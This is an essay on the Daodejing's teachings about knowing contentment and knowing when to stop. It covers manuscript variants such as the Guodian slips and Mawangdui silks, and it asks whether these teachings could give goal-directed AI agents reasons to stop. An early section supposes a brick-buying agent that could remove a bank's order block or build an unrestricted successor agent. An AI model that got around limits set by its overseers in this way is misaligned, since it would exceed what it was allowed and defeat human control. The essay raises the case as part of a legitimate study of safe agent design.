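# Knowing Contentment and Knowing When to Stop: Daoist Restraint and Goal-Directed AI Agents

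## What is the Daodejing, and why ask whether its advice suits AI agents?

The *Daodejing* is a Chinese classic of about five thousand characters in 81 short chapters, many of them partly in verse. Scholars also call it the *Laozi*, after its traditional author, the "Old Master", and older English books spell it *Tao Te Ching*. The title means roughly "Classic of the Way and Virtue". The Way, or Dao, is the source and underlying order of everything, and *de*, "virtue" or power, is what each thing has from it. The *Daodejing* and the *Zhuangzi*, another book from about the fourth century BCE, are the main early sources of what later scholars grouped as Daoism. Readers have never agreed on what the *Daodejing* means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Laozi* cites one count of some seven hundred commentaries and another of more than two thousand translations.

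Much of the Daodejing is advice about restraint. People, and rulers above all, should want less and interfere less, and whoever knows when to stop stays out of danger. Engineers are now building software agents that pursue goals, and some keep running long after they should have stopped. To judge whether the old advice gives such an agent a reason to stop, we first need to know something about the book, including who was giving the advice and to whom.

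### A book by many hands

The traditional story comes from Sima Qian, a Han dynasty court historian who wrote in about 100 BCE. In his telling, Laozi kept the archives at the court of Zhou, watched the dynasty decline, and left. At the frontier, an official named Yin Xi asked him to write down his teachings. Laozi wrote a book in two parts, and nobody saw him again.

Few scholars outside China now accept all of this. Eno (2010), in the introduction to his translation *Daodejing*, holds that Laozi never existed and that several very different authors and editors compiled the text over perhaps a century, with the present form dating perhaps from the third century BCE. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that Laozi may have been a real teacher, an older contemporary of Confucius, whose followers passed on his sayings. The two accounts give similar histories of the book itself. In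 the encyclopedia's reconstruction, people probably began writing down sayings under Laozi's name in the later fifth century BCE, rival collections grew and merged during the fourth, and the text was fairly stable by the middle of the third. Scholars disagree about the date that the linguistic evidence supports. Liu Xiaogan thinks the rhymes support the traditional early date, while William Baxter puts the bulk of the text in the early or middle fourth century.

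Composite authorship affects how much unity a reader should expect. Eno doubts that any consistent philosophy lay behind the text as it grew, while the encyclopedia's entry argues that the compilers selected and arranged their material with some care. Either way, if two chapters give different reasons for stopping, a reader need not merge them, since different people may have written the two passages.

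In 1993, archaeologists opened a tomb at Guodian, in Hubei province, that dates from around 300 BCE and held the oldest surviving manuscript of material from the *Daodejing*. About 2,000 of the characters on the tomb's roughly 800 bamboo slips match parts of the book. The largest of the three groups of slips has material from chapters 9, 32, 44 and 46, which contain most of the advice about having enough and stopping, and from chapter 40, on reversal. Chapter 33, where contentment counts as wealth, is missing. Its absence shows little, because nobody knows whether the slips are an early stage of the book or selections from a longer one. *The Annotated Laozi* (2023) leaves both possibilities open.

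The next oldest are two silk manuscripts from Mawangdui, near Changsha, found in a tomb sealed in 168 BCE. They contain all the chapters of the current text but put the half on *de* before the half on the Dao. In 2009, Peking University received a nearly complete set of bamboo slips. Most specialists date the slips to the Han dynasty, but at least one, Xing Wen, considers them a forgery. Before these finds, readers knew the book mainly through the received text, which came down with two commentaries. One is attributed to Heshang Gong, a legendary riverside sage, and the other is by Wang Bi, a philosopher who died in 249 CE at about twenty-three. Later editors altered the text that now accompanies Wang Bi's commentary, so it differs slightly from the one he read. Chapter numbers in this report follow the received text.

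The Daodejing's advice was often meant for rulers. The states of the time were fighting one another with growing ferocity, philosophers competed to persuade their kings, and few people outside the elite had access to books. The sage, whom the compilers hold up for imitation, is frequently a ruler too. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading the book as statecraft alone because, on its account, good order in the state depends on the ruler governing his own desires, which anybody can work at. Eno adds that the book became popular with the ruling class of late classical China because it seemed to offer wealth and power to those who gave up their interest in them. A king who practises restraint for that reason is still pursuing wealth and power.

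### Five terms

*Zhizu* means "knowing contentment", or more literally "knowing what is enough". It requires both recognising that what one has suffices and being satisfied with it, since someone can accept that he has all the grain he will ever need and still want his neighbour's. D'Ambrosio (2023), in *Boundary of the Sky*, translates it as "awareness of contentment". O'Neill (2026), in *Natural but not ziran*, takes up Matthew Duperon's warning that *zhizu* is more than a calculation. Duperon ties it to the bodily practice of cultivating breath, and O'Neill extends this to practices of drawing back in general.

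*Zhizhi* means knowing when to stop, and then stopping. Its two syllables are spelled the same in English letters but are different characters, "know" and "stop". It concerns what a person is in the middle of doing, whereas *zhizu* concerns what a person has and wants. In chapter 32, a ruler who has begun handing out names and titles needs to know when to stop. O'Neill translates *zhizhi* as "mastering cessation", which conveys that it is a skill as well as a piece of knowledge.

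*Wu wei* literally means "without acting", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy denies that it means total inaction and notes that the text does not rule out all war. It reads *wu wei* as a contrast with action driven by self-serving desire. Translators have tried "effortless action" and "non-coercive action", but the first describes what acting is like for the person who acts, while the second describes how the action affects others. An action can have either quality without the other, since a practised tyrant might crush a village without effort and a nervous young king might struggle to leave one alone.

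*Ziran* combines "self" and "so", and means what is so of itself, the course things take when nobody forces them. In modern Chinese the word means "nature", but that usage dates from translations of the late nineteenth century, and it makes readers think of the natural world where the compilers were often thinking of people. Chapter 17 ranks rulers, and under the best one, whom the people barely notice, the work gets done and the people say it happened to them "self-so". The term therefore pairs with *wu wei*. In a reading O'Neill takes from Wang Zhongjiang, the ruler's part is *wu wei* and the people's part is *ziran*.

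Chapter 40 describes reversal (*fan*) as the way the Dao moves. The character means both turning into an opposite and going back to where one began. What has gone far returns, and adding to a thing both increases and diminishes it. O'Neill uses reversal to explain why anybody should hold back if the good course is the unforced one. He argues that the world, as the *Daodejing* describes it, both unfolds and returns, and that knowing contentment and knowing when to stop belong to the return. Scholars more often associate the two ideals closely with *ziran*, so his view is one position in an ongoing debate.

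### An agent and a hundred bricks

A king of the Warring States is a useful precedent for a powerful machine. Officials could stop a subject who took too much, but nobody could stop the king except a stronger king. Anyone advising him to stop therefore had to give him a reason, because they could not rely on enforcement.

Most software has never had to decide when to stop. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) compares the agent with the process, the unit in which an operating system runs a program. A process executes instructions that somebody wrote in advance. Its resource limits come from outside, and its ending is "simply an event, never a decision to be weighed". An agent works out its own course of action from a goal, its observations and its memory. Foster lists runaway resource consumption among the recurring failures of agents. A *goal-directed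 agent* is a system that chooses its actions by how well they serve a goal.

Suppose a woman laying a garden path tells a purchasing agent to collect 100 old bricks. What the agent does depends greatly on how that instruction becomes a goal.

If the agent scores outcomes by the number of bricks and looks for the highest score, it is a *maximiser*, an agent that seeks the best available outcome. This is close to the classical picture of rationality in AI, which *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes as always acting to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent believes each one to be. Such an agent would not aim for exactly 100 bricks, because 200 would score higher and a brickworks could produce even more.

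A *satisficer* accepts any outcome above a set level. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who proposed in the 1950s that decision-makers with limited time and knowledge settle for an option that is good enough. The satisficing agent finds a builder's yard with 100 bricks, decides that is enough, and stops looking.

A *goal cap* instead changes the scoring, so that more of the goal counts for nothing beyond a set limit. If *n* is the number of bricks, the capped score is min(*n*, 100), so 60 bricks score 60, while 100 and 5,000 both score 100. A satisficer and a capped maximiser may both end up with 100 bricks, but they choose differently. The capped maximiser still looks for the best plan. A 101st brick adds nothing to its score if the first 100 are sound, but may be worth having as a spare in case one is cracked. The same can happen when an instruction has a definite end point.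 The optimal agent in *General agents contain world models* (2025) makes achieving its goal as probable as possible, and that probability can nearly always be raised a little.

Suppose the agent can inspect and change its own workings. Its goal is to have as many bricks as possible, and the woman's bank has added a block on orders past 100. The agent could get more bricks without the block. If it can remove the block, or write a second agent that lacks it, its instructions give it a reason to do so, even if it isn't malicious or rebellious. The limit holds only while the agent is too weak or too ignorant to get around it.

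A goal or limit is *reflectively stable* if an agent would keep it after examining it and being able to change it. According to Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability*, an entry in a reference work on AI alignment, an agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, given the choice of how to build a successor or rewrite its own code, it will only build one that thinks similarly in that respect. A satisficer can fail this test. It would approve another satisficer as its replacement, but it may also approve a maximiser, because handing the job to a maximiser looks good enough too.

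A reason the agent accepts may last longer than a block. A machine accepts a reason to stop when stopping comes out better by the standards it already uses to choose, which need not involve any inner conviction. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* explains why such standards tend to persist. An agent that picks actions by their consequences, and understands that its future conduct depends on its future preferences, will try to keep its current preferences because a successor with different ones would act differently. It would therefore also protect a limit that is part of those preferences, but would have reason to remove one that merely obstructs them.

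This is only a tendency. Wanting stable preferences does not give an agent the skill to preserve them through a rewrite, as Arbital also notes. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that a very capable system might also have reasons to alter its own goals, such as making its promises credible or resisting blackmail. An agent that had accepted a reason to stop might also drop it if other parties made holding it a disadvantage.

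### What would count as success

A Daoist reason for stopping would help a goal-directed agent if it passed three tests.

1. The agent can accept it. The reason has to count by the agent's own standards, and go on counting after the agent has examined it. "Stop, because the bank says so" fails with an agent that wants only bricks. A reason that works on people through fatigue or fear of death may fail as well, if the agent has nothing comparable.

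2. It tells the agent where to stop. An agent might accept that excess is bad and still have no idea whether excess begins at 100 bricks, at 110 with some spares, or at the second recount of the pile. The point does not have to be a number, but the agent must be able to recognise it on arrival.

3. It keeps its force as the agent grows stronger. Simon's satisficing shows how a sensible reason can fade. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) describes a decision-maker who stops searching when the likely gain no longer justifies the effort. That is a good reason to stop, and it even says where. But it depends on the price of effort. Give the agent faster hardware and a thousand copies of itself, and the same rule that once sent it home after three builder's yards will have it searching every yard in the country.

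## What does the text say about having enough and knowing when to stop?

The lines about having enough and knowing when to stop total fewer than a hundred characters across five short chapters, and translators disagree about them in ways that change the advice. Chapter 44 is the best place to begin because it has *zhizu* and *zhizhi* side by side.

### Name, body and goods

Chapter 44 opens with three questions: which is dearer, name or body (*ming yu shen shu qin*); which is worth more, body or goods (*shen yu huo shu duo*); and which does the harm, getting or losing (*de yu wang shu bing*)? The first two are easy, because a person can survive without fame or property but not without a body. The next couplet points towards "getting" as the answer to the third, though most people would say "losing". In it, strong attachment is sure to cost a great deal (*shen ai bi da fei*), and a large store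 is sure to bring large losses (*hou cang bi duo wang*). People can lose only what they have acquired, so getting makes the loss possible.

The advice comes next: *zhi zu bu ru, zhi zhi bu dai, ke yi chang jiu*. Whoever knows what is enough meets no disgrace, whoever knows when to stop meets no danger, and such a person can last a long time. Disgrace damages a name and danger threatens a body, so the conclusion covers two of the three things in the opening questions and leaves out goods.

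The word *ai*, "attachment" above, is an ordinary word for love, and translators render it differently. In *The Tao Te Ching*, a translation of the Guodian slips, Henricks (2000) has great attachments of any kind leading to waste, which implies that a reader should not be too attached to his possessions and reputation. O'Neill has "deep sympathy" and reads the line as also warning against caring too much for others. Henricks's version seems more natural, because the other half of the couplet is about hoarding.

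Chapter 33 is a series of short definitions. Someone who knows others is clever, and someone who knows himself has clarity. Someone who overcomes others has force, and someone who overcomes himself is strong. The next definition is *zhi zu zhe fu*, "whoever knows enough is rich." Taken literally, this means that wealth doesn't depend on how much someone owns. A farmer with one field can be rich if he knows he has enough, and a king with a full treasury can be poor if he doesn't.

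In the next line, a person who acts forcefully has determination, and it is hard to tell whether that is praise. O'Neill thinks it is faint praise at most, since the striver has only determination while the contented person has wealth. But the better quality comes second in the two preceding couplets, and if this one follows the same pattern, determination should rank above wealth. Perhaps the compilers admired both. A man can know that he has enough grain and still work hard at mending his roof, so chapter 33 is poor evidence that contentment means giving up effort.

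### Stopping partway

Chapter 32 deals with a process that has already begun. The Dao is nameless, like uncarved wood, and if lords and kings could keep to it, everything would submit to them unasked. Sweet dew falls evenly on everyone without anyone ordering it. The chapter then says that with the first cutting, there are names (*shi zhi you ming*). This *zhi* is yet another word, meaning to cut or to regulate. O'Neill translates it as carving, and Henricks as regulating or putting into order. The names include political titles, and *ming*, the word for names here, means reputation in chapter 44.

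The text then advises that once there are names, one must also know to stop (*ming yi ji you, fu yi jiang zhi zhi*), and that knowing to stop is the way to avoid danger (*zhi zhi suo yi bu dai*). A ruler has already left the nameless state by handing out the first title. He can still refrain from handing out more and more, and nothing here tells him to abolish titles.

Whether this passage in chapter 32 is about stopping depends on a single character. In the Guodian slips, Henricks reads 知止, "know to stop". The transcription in *郭店*, in the Chinese Text Project's online library of early Chinese texts, has 知之, "know it", which differs in modern pronunciation only by its tone. On that reading, a ruler who has created names should understand them, and his understanding keeps him safe. Henricks's reading is more likely. Chapter 44, which belongs to the same group of slips, says that whoever knows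 when to stop will be safe, and the two transcriptions agree there. The Guodian version of chapter 37, as Henricks reads it, also has the same phrase as chapter 32 with "enough" in place of "stop". The two chapters would then form a pair, as the two phrases do in chapter 44.

The slips have a black square after the first four lines of chapter 32. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such squares often mark the end of a section, and the sections generally match the chapters of the received text, so a square in mid-chapter is unexpected. *Representation of Daoist Knowledge Based on Philological Readings* (2025), a study of Henricks's translation, reports that he takes the square as a sign of two distinct passages. In his view, later editors treated them as one chapter because the first mentions namelessness and the second mentions names. If he is right, the advice to stop originally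 belonged to a passage about dew and regulation, and the uncarved wood to a separate saying. O'Neill's interpretation of stopping as a return towards the uncarved wood relies partly on reading the two passages together.

Chapter 9 uses another word for stopping, *yi*, which means to leave off. The line *chi er ying zhi, bu ruo yi* says that to hold a thing and go on filling it is not as good as leaving off, and the image is of a vessel close to the brim. The next line differs between transcriptions of the same slips. Henricks has fast water gathering against something that cannot hold out for long, while the Chinese Text Project has a blade that somebody hammers to a fine edge and cannot keep sharp. Only the blade is clearly a warning about one's own excess, because it fails when its owner keeps working on it, whereas a bank gives way under pressure its owner may not have chosen.

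According to the rest of chapter 9, nobody can guard a room full of gold and jade, and people who grow arrogant with wealth and rank bring trouble on themselves. The chapter ends with *gong sui shen tui, tian zhi dao*, "when the work is done, withdraw, for that is heaven's way." The word for the person who withdraws is *shen*, the same word translated as "body" in chapter 44.

Chapter 9 opens by advising people to stop filling a vessel before it is full, but ends by advising them to withdraw after their work is complete. An official who abandoned a canal nine-tenths dug would follow the first piece of advice but not the second. The two are consistent only if the vessel stands for what a person accumulates and the work for what he was there to do. This is a reasonable reading, though the chapter never states the distinction.

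Chapter 12 has neither *zhizu* nor *zhizhi*, but it belongs with the others because it is about taking in too much. The five colours blind the eyes, the five tones deafen the ears, and the five tastes dull the palate. Riding and hunting madden the heart, and goods that are hard to get obstruct a person's conduct. Therefore the sage is *wei fu bu wei mu*, "for the stomach, not for the eyes", and he rejects "that" and takes "this". O'Neill explains the preference by distance, since the eyes reach for what is far away and the stomach deals with what is close and necessary for survival. Eating enough also makes a person feel full, while looking at things produces no comparable feeling.

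### Chapter 46 and the fault of wanting

In the best-known form of chapter 46, people send their swift horses back to manure the fields when the world has the Dao, and war horses breed on the outskirts when it lacks the Dao. The chapter then lists three evils, including *huo mo da yu bu zhi zu* (no calamity is greater than not knowing contentment). It closes with *zhi zu zhi zu, chang zu yi*, roughly "the enough of knowing enough is always enough".

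Murphy (2006) compared the manuscripts line by line in a master's thesis, *A Comparison of the Guodian and Mawangdui Laozi Texts*, and found that the oldest copy, the Guodian version, doesn't mention horses. It contains only the three evils and the closing line, with the evils in a different order and one of them worded differently.

| Version | Horses | The evils, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Guodian slips, about 300 BCE | No | Wanting too much; wanting to get; not knowing enough |
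| Mawangdui silks, from a tomb of 168 BCE | Yes | What can be desired; not knowing enough; wanting to get |
| Received text, longer form | Yes | What can be desired; not knowing enough; wanting to get |
| Received text, Wang Bi form | Yes | Not knowing enough; wanting to get |

Part of the passage is illegible on both silk manuscripts, and Murphy fills the gaps from the received text. The longer received form appears in Yang Jwing-Ming's *The Dao De Jing* (2018), a popular book that interprets the classic through qigong, a system of breathing and movement exercises. The online commentary *Chapter 46* prints the Wang Bi form, which lacks the line on desire.

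The passage reads more smoothly in the slips' order, where "not knowing enough" comes last and the closing line picks up the phrase, *zhi zu zhi wei zu, ci heng zu yi* (knowing enough to be enough, this is lasting sufficiency). In the later order, "wanting to get" comes between them, which changes the emphasis more than the teaching. The change in the closing line from *heng* to *chang*, both meaning "constant", probably has a political cause. Murphy explains that later copyists avoided *heng* because it was the personal name of the emperor Liu Heng, who reigned from 179 to 156 BCE.

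The change in the line about desire is more serious. The slips have *shen yu*, excessive desire, where the silks and the longer received text have *ke yu*. *Ke* means "can" or "may", so *ke yu* could mean what is desirable or the act of approving a desire. Murphy translates it as "that which can be desired" and O'Neill as "to allow desires". James Legge, the nineteenth-century translator whose version Sacred Texts reproduces, wrote "to sanction ambition". Yang's "greediness" brings back an idea of excess that *ke yu* does not contain.

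Suppose a farmer with one good field wants his neighbour's field too. If the fault is excessive desire, he may have done nothing wrong, since wanting one more field could be moderate. If the fault is allowing desires, he is already wrong, however small the field. If the fault lies in desirable things, the remedy is to keep them out of his sight. Every version includes the fault of wanting to get, *yu de*. By that standard, he is wrong to want something he lacks but free to enjoy what he has.

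Only the Guodian wording is about moderation, so it is the only one that requires the reader to find out where excess begins. It is also the oldest wording, but that is a weak reason to prefer it, because Henricks regards the slips as copies of copies, from at least three originals, and other versions were probably in circulation by the time they were made. All four forms in the table agree that not knowing what is enough is a calamity.

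### What happens to the war horses

The lines about horses make chapter 46 read naturally as advice about war. Han Fei, a political thinker of the third century BCE whom Yang quotes, read it that way. He explains that a ruler who has the Dao seldom sends out troops and forbids luxury at home, so his people don't need horses for war or luxury and put their effort into farming. A ruler without the Dao oppresses his subjects and invades his neighbours, until he has lost so many horses that even pregnant mares must serve near the front. On this reading, the line about war horses means that they give birth by the battlefield, whereas in O'Neill's version people breed them on the outskirts, and in Legge's the horses breed in the borderlands. In all these versions, the person who doesn't know contentment is a king who wants more territory, and the calamity is the war he starts.

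Without the horses, the same words apply to anyone with a full barn and an eye on the next one.

Murphy offers two explanations for the gap. One is based on punctuation. The older Mawangdui silk manuscript has a black dot between the lines about horses and the list of evils, and dots seem to separate some of its chapters. The received chapter 46 was therefore probably two sayings that editors later combined. *Representation of Daoist Knowledge Based on Philological Readings* reports that Henricks also treats the Guodian passage as self-contained.

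Murphy's other explanation is that the compiler left out the passage about horses on purpose. He thinks the slips are a selection from a longer text, and he finds that they generally lack the harshest lines against war. A cup in the tomb has an inscription that may mean "Teacher of the Eastern Palace". The dead man would then have been a tutor to the heir of Chu, who would have had no use for the view that war shows the Dao to be absent. Scholars dispute the inscription, though, and the slips include the part of chapter 31 that says a victor should behave as if at a funeral and that whoever finds weapons beautiful delights in killing. Murphy classes such lines as guidance for conducting a war, which seems too favorable to his theory. If the passages about horses and evils were two separate sayings, a compiler could have copied one and skipped the other without trying to avoid offending a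 prince.

Murphy also looks for patterns in the chapters missing from the slips. He puts chapter 12 among those that might have offended a ruling-class audience. Chapter 33 is one of eleven that fit none of his categories, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from its absence.

Even without the horses, the Guodian passage has a political setting. It sits between chapter 66, on a sage who leads his people by placing himself below them, and chapter 30, on how to advise a ruler about arms. Chapter 30 has its own stopping rule there, *shan zhe guo er yi*: a good commander achieves his result and leaves it at that. Chapter 9 uses the same word, *yi*, for leaving off. Whoever arranged the slips apparently thought that contentment belonged with good rule and limited war. So a political reading of chapter 46 has support from 300 BCE, but that support comes from the neighbouring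 chapters and is too weak to show that the calamity of not knowing contentment was about war from the start.

Chapters 44, 40 and 9 also stand together on the slips, in that order, so a reader went straight from knowing when to stop to the movement of reversal, then to withdrawing when the work is done. Murphy thinks these chapters are about how to avoid physical harm and the loss of possessions or reputation.

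### Knowing or mastering

*Zhizu* and *zhizhi* share the same verb, the everyday word for knowing. O'Neill translates it as "know" before "enough" in chapters 33 and 44, but as "master" before "cessation" in chapters 32 and 44 and before "satisfaction" in chapter 46.

Chapter 44 says that whoever knows when to stop will meet no danger. In the ordinary English sense, a man can know that three cups of wine are enough for him, drink a fourth, and fall off his horse. The chapter's claim makes sense only if knowing when to stop includes stopping, which is a good argument for translating the word as "mastering". But that translation has a drawback. Someone who recognises that he has enough is right about something he could have got wrong, while "mastering satisfaction" could describe a person who has trained himself to feel satisfied with anything, including too little to live on.

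*Zu* is also hard to translate because it means both "enough" and "contentment". Henricks translates the same two characters as "know contentment" in chapter 44 and "knowing when one has enough" in chapter 46. The "when" suggests a point on a scale that a person reaches and ought to notice, whereas "know contentment" doesn't require a scale. Legge translates the calamity as "to be discontented with one's lot", but the lot is his own addition. It turns the line into a warning against rising above one's station, although the readers who most needed the warning were kings and *bu zhi zu* doesn't mention station.

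### No amount and no method

None of these chapters gives a figure for what is enough, such as how much grain a household needs, how many titles a court can bear, or how large a state should grow. Perhaps the compilers thought no figure could be right for everybody, since an amount that suits a farmer would starve a garrison. The chapters also give no method for working out one's own figure, such as counting, comparing this year with last year, asking somebody else, or waiting a season before deciding.

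Several lines come close to giving a test for when to stop. Chapter 9 says to withdraw when the work is done, which is clear enough for someone building a bridge but much less clear for a king securing his state, because there is always another border to secure. Chapter 30 has the same weakness, since a commander can stop at his result only if he decided beforehand what it would be. Chapter 32 places the need to stop after names have come into existence, but doesn't say whether that means after ten titles or a thousand.

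A person can use the questions in chapter 44 to check whether their next acquisition would harm their health or safety. This works if they can foresee the harm. With a hoard they often can't, because the loss comes years later, when thieves or a hostile army have heard about it. The stomach in chapter 12 is the most reliable guide, but it works only for food. The body gives no similar signal when a person has enough land.

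Chapter 46 doesn't define "enough" either, though its last line looks like a definition. Murphy translates the version on the silks as "Recognizing enough as enough is to constantly have enough". Every term in it depends on "enough", so readers can agree with the line if they already know what is enough for them, but they can't learn that from it.

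## What reasons does it give for stopping?

The chapters that leave "enough" undefined still give four different arguments for stopping there: a large hoard leads to loss, a whirlwind is over by noon, a contented man is already rich, and people do well when their ruler leaves them alone. The compilers never present these as arguments and sometimes move from one to another within a few lines, so the table adds premises they left unstated.

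| Reason | Chapters | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 9, 44 | The more a person has, the likelier he is to lose it. He wants to keep it, and to stay alive. So past some point he should stop adding to it. |
| Reversal | 23, 40, 42 | Whatever people push far enough turns back. They want what they have to last. So they should stop before the turn. |
| Sufficiency | 33, 46 | Having enough depends on what a person has compared with what he wants. This person has all he wants and knows it. So more would add nothing. |
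| Non-interference | 17, 64 | People and things do better on their own course than under force. The ruler wants them to do well. So he should stop once they can go on without him. |

The danger and reversal arguments are for people who want to keep what they have, while the non-interference argument is for people who care how others fare. The four arguments need not fit together, since many people worked on the book. *Self Fulfillment*, an essay on interpreting the *Daodejing*, warns that readers have often built impressive systems that the writers may never have had in mind. Keeping the arguments separate also means that a flaw in one need not undermine the others.

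### More to lose

Chapter 44 warns that a large store brings large losses, but that alone is no reason to keep a small one. If bandits rob one barn in ten, regardless of how much grain is inside, then on average a farmer with 100 sacks will lose more than a farmer with 50, but will still have 90 left, compared with 45.

The argument holds only if the chance of loss rises as a person stores more. Chapter 9 supports this premise with the claims that nobody can guard a room full of gold and jade and that arrogance about wealth brings its own trouble.

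Suppose holding *x* units carries an *x* per cent chance of losing everything. The expected holding, meaning the average over many people in the same position, is then *x*(1 − *x*/100). Someone with 10 units has a 90 per cent chance of keeping them, so the expected holding is 9. It peaks at 25 for someone with 50 units and falls back to 9 for someone with 90. The person with 90 units is therefore no better off, on average, than the person with 10, despite the extra effort of acquiring them.

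The expected holding peaks at 50 units because a 51st would reduce it. The 51st unit has a 49 per cent chance of surviving, which adds 0.49 to the expected holding, but it also raises the chance of losing the first 50 by one percentage point, which subtracts 0.50. Each later unit reduces the expected holding by more.

The calculation so far counts only goods, but chapter 44 begins by asking whether the body is worth more than goods. Suppose that the thieves who take everything also kill the owner, and that he values his life at 50 units. His expected total is now (*x* + 50)(1 − *x*/100), which peaks at 25 units of goods instead of 50. If he values his life at 100 units, he does best to hoard nothing. Anyone who answers as the compilers expected, that the body is worth more, should therefore stop much earlier than someone who considers only his property.

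The numbers are invented, and the chapters don't say how fast danger grows. The argument works wherever risk rises quickly enough as the holding grows. It is weaker for possessions such as soldiers, which bring safety as well as risk.

### Whirlwinds and hoards

Unlike the danger argument, which depends on a thief, a rival or an invading army, the reversal argument holds that the excess itself does the damage, as with the over-sharpened blade in chapter 9. Chapter 42 makes the general claim that adding to things takes away from them.

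Chapter 23 comes closest to offering evidence. A whirlwind does not last a morning and a downpour does not last a day. Heaven and earth produce these storms, and if even they cannot sustain such force, human beings cannot either. O'Neill applies this to government. The chapter opens with sparse speech, which can mean that a ruler issues few orders. On that reading, a sudden burst of erratic orders would resemble the downpour and produce nothing stable. He also notes that storms are as natural as mild weather, so the chapter's advice cannot be to imitate nature in general.

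This is a weak argument about wealth. Heaven and earth cannot sustain a whirlwind, but they sustain mountains for a very long time, and drizzle stops too. The weather shows at most that violent things are brief, not that they turn into their opposites or that a slowly growing hoard is much like a whirlwind.

The *Daodejing* also describes other kinds of reversal that give no reason to stop. In chapter 2, once people know some things as beautiful, others are already ugly, because judgements come in pairs. In chapter 78, soft water overcomes what is hard, a surprising fact about strength. Chapter 4 is more useful because it recommends blunting what is sharp and dimming what is bright. O'Neill takes this as advice to bring extreme states back towards their opposites.

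The strength of the argument depends on what kind of claim reversal is. If it is an observed regularity, exceptions should count against it, and they are easy to find. The tree in chapter 64 grows from a tiny sprout until it fills a person's arms, and nothing in the chapter makes it shrink again. If a defender replies that the tree will fall eventually, then no tree could ever count against the claim, because there is always more time for it to fall. Such a claim can't help a farmer decide whether to buy another field this spring.

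Chapter 40 sounds more like metaphysics. It describes reversal as the Dao's movement and says that things come from presence and presence from non-presence. In chapter 25, the Dao's greatness leads it to proceed, then to become distant, and then to return. Whether this movement could affect a king's treasury depends on what the Dao is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two traditional answers. In the commentary attributed to Heshang Gong, the Dao is the source of *qi*, the vital energy that forms heaven, earth and people, and it continues to regulate the world. On this reading, its movement is a real process that could affect the treasury. For Wang Bi, the Dao is a ground on which things depend logically, much as two presupposes one. Returning to such a ground is not an event, so it would not empty the treasury.

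Even on Heshang Gong's view, if everything turns back, moderate holdings do too, and the man who stopped at 50 units has gained nothing by stopping. The metaphysical claim supports stopping only if excess turns back sooner or more violently than moderation. Chapter 23 suggests such a difference by singling out violent weather, but chapter 40 makes no exceptions.

The remaining possibility is that reversal is a maxim, advice for people who want to last and cannot see the turning point in advance. A maxim can be worth following even if it has exceptions. Most people who walk on a frozen river in March get across, but it is still sensible to tell children not to. This reading seems the most defensible, and it suits chapter 4, but it makes reversal only as reliable as the experience it is based on. *Metaphors in the Laozi* argues that metaphors were instrumental in forming the book's worldview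 and its paradoxes. If so, the compilers may have drawn the idea of reversal partly from things like storms, and anyone who extends it to money or territory needs evidence about those subjects.

### Having and wanting

According to chapter 33, whoever knows they have enough is rich. That makes sense if being rich depends on how much a person has compared with how much she wants. A woman who has 50 units and wants 100 is 50 short. Her neighbour also has 50 but wants only 40, so she has enough, with 10 to spare.

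The first woman could close the gap by getting 50 more units or by wanting 50 fewer. Getting more works only if her wants stay where they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic needs, which it counts as part of naturalness, from desire that feeds self-gratification and has no end. Suppose she always wants twice what she has. When she reaches 100 she wants 200 and is 100 short, and when she reaches 200 she is 200 short, four times her original shortfall. If she closes the gap by acquiring things, it can open again next year, whereas wanting less keeps it closed for as long as her wants stay modest. This may be what chapter 46 means by calling the enough of knowing enough "always" enough.

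A serious objection to measuring wealth this way is that a servant who owns 5 units and has learned to want only 5 would count as lacking nothing, however badly his master treats him. *The Happy Slave Isn't Free* (2019) discusses a similar problem in the *Zhuangzi*. An influential line of interpretation, beginning with the commentator Guo Xiang (d. 312 CE), equates freedom with contentment, so a slave who no longer minds his slavery would be free. The paper rejects the view that contentment leads to freedom, and the same doubt applies to the view that it makes people rich.

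A minimum standard for basic needs would answer part of the objection. If the servant needs 20 units to live decently, he is 15 short no matter how little he wants. Chapter 33 sets no such minimum, though chapter 12 comes close, since its sage provides for the stomach. But a minimum deals only with deprivation, so a well-fed slave could meet it and still have a legitimate complaint.

The sufficiency argument is also unlikely to persuade anyone who isn't already content. The woman who wants 100 units can agree that she would have enough if she wanted 40, and still want 100. The warning of calamity in chapter 46 appeals instead to her fear of what her wants will lead to. That fear may first get her to want less. Once she does, the sufficiency argument gives her a reason to stop that doesn't depend on the danger.

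### Contentment and breath

Defining contentment as what people have minus what they want makes it seem a matter of accounting, which is the reading Duperon warned against. O'Neill adds that this reading is very tempting because modern Western readers already know how to reason about what happens to people who pursue gain without limit. Duperon instead links contentment to breath cultivation, in a 2017 article that reads the *Daodejing* alongside the *Neiye*, an early text on self-cultivation.

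The *Neiye*, or "Inward Training", consists of 26 units of rhymed verse. In *Daoist Apophatic Meditation*, Roth dates it to around 350 BCE and considers it China's earliest work on breath meditation. He thinks it is probably older than the *Daodejing* because it shows far fewer signs of reworking. He also describes *Techniques of the Mind I*, a related work from the following century that recommends inner cultivation to rulers as the foundation of good government.

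The arithmetic takes a person's wants as given, so it cannot explain how someone who wants 100 units comes to want 40. If Duperon is right, years of training might explain that change. They might also calm someone who has done the arithmetic correctly and is still restless.

The *Daodejing* offers little support for the link with breathing. *The Contemplative Foundations of Classical Daoism* describes the reference to concentrating *qi* in chapter 10 as a passing mention, and none of the chapters on having enough refers to breath. Duperon's link therefore depends on how far the *Neiye* can be used to interpret the *Daodejing*. O'Neill's wider version, which includes even the return of the horses to the fields in chapter 46, relies less on the *Neiye*. The warning about calculation seems right whether or not the compilers had breathing exercises in mind, since the man who drank a fourth cup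 of wine also knew the right number of cups.

### Leaving people to get on with it

The non-interference argument is about what a ruler does to others rather than what he owns. Two models for it are the barely noticed ruler of chapter 17 and the sage of chapter 64, who supports the ten thousand things in their own course and does not dare to act on them.

"Does not dare" suggests the danger argument again, and the chapter also says that those who act on things will suffer defeat and those who grasp things will lose them. In Henricks's translation of the Guodian slips, however, the sage *cannot* act on the ten thousand things, which has less to do with fear. On that wording, forcing them is incompatible with helping them along their own course.

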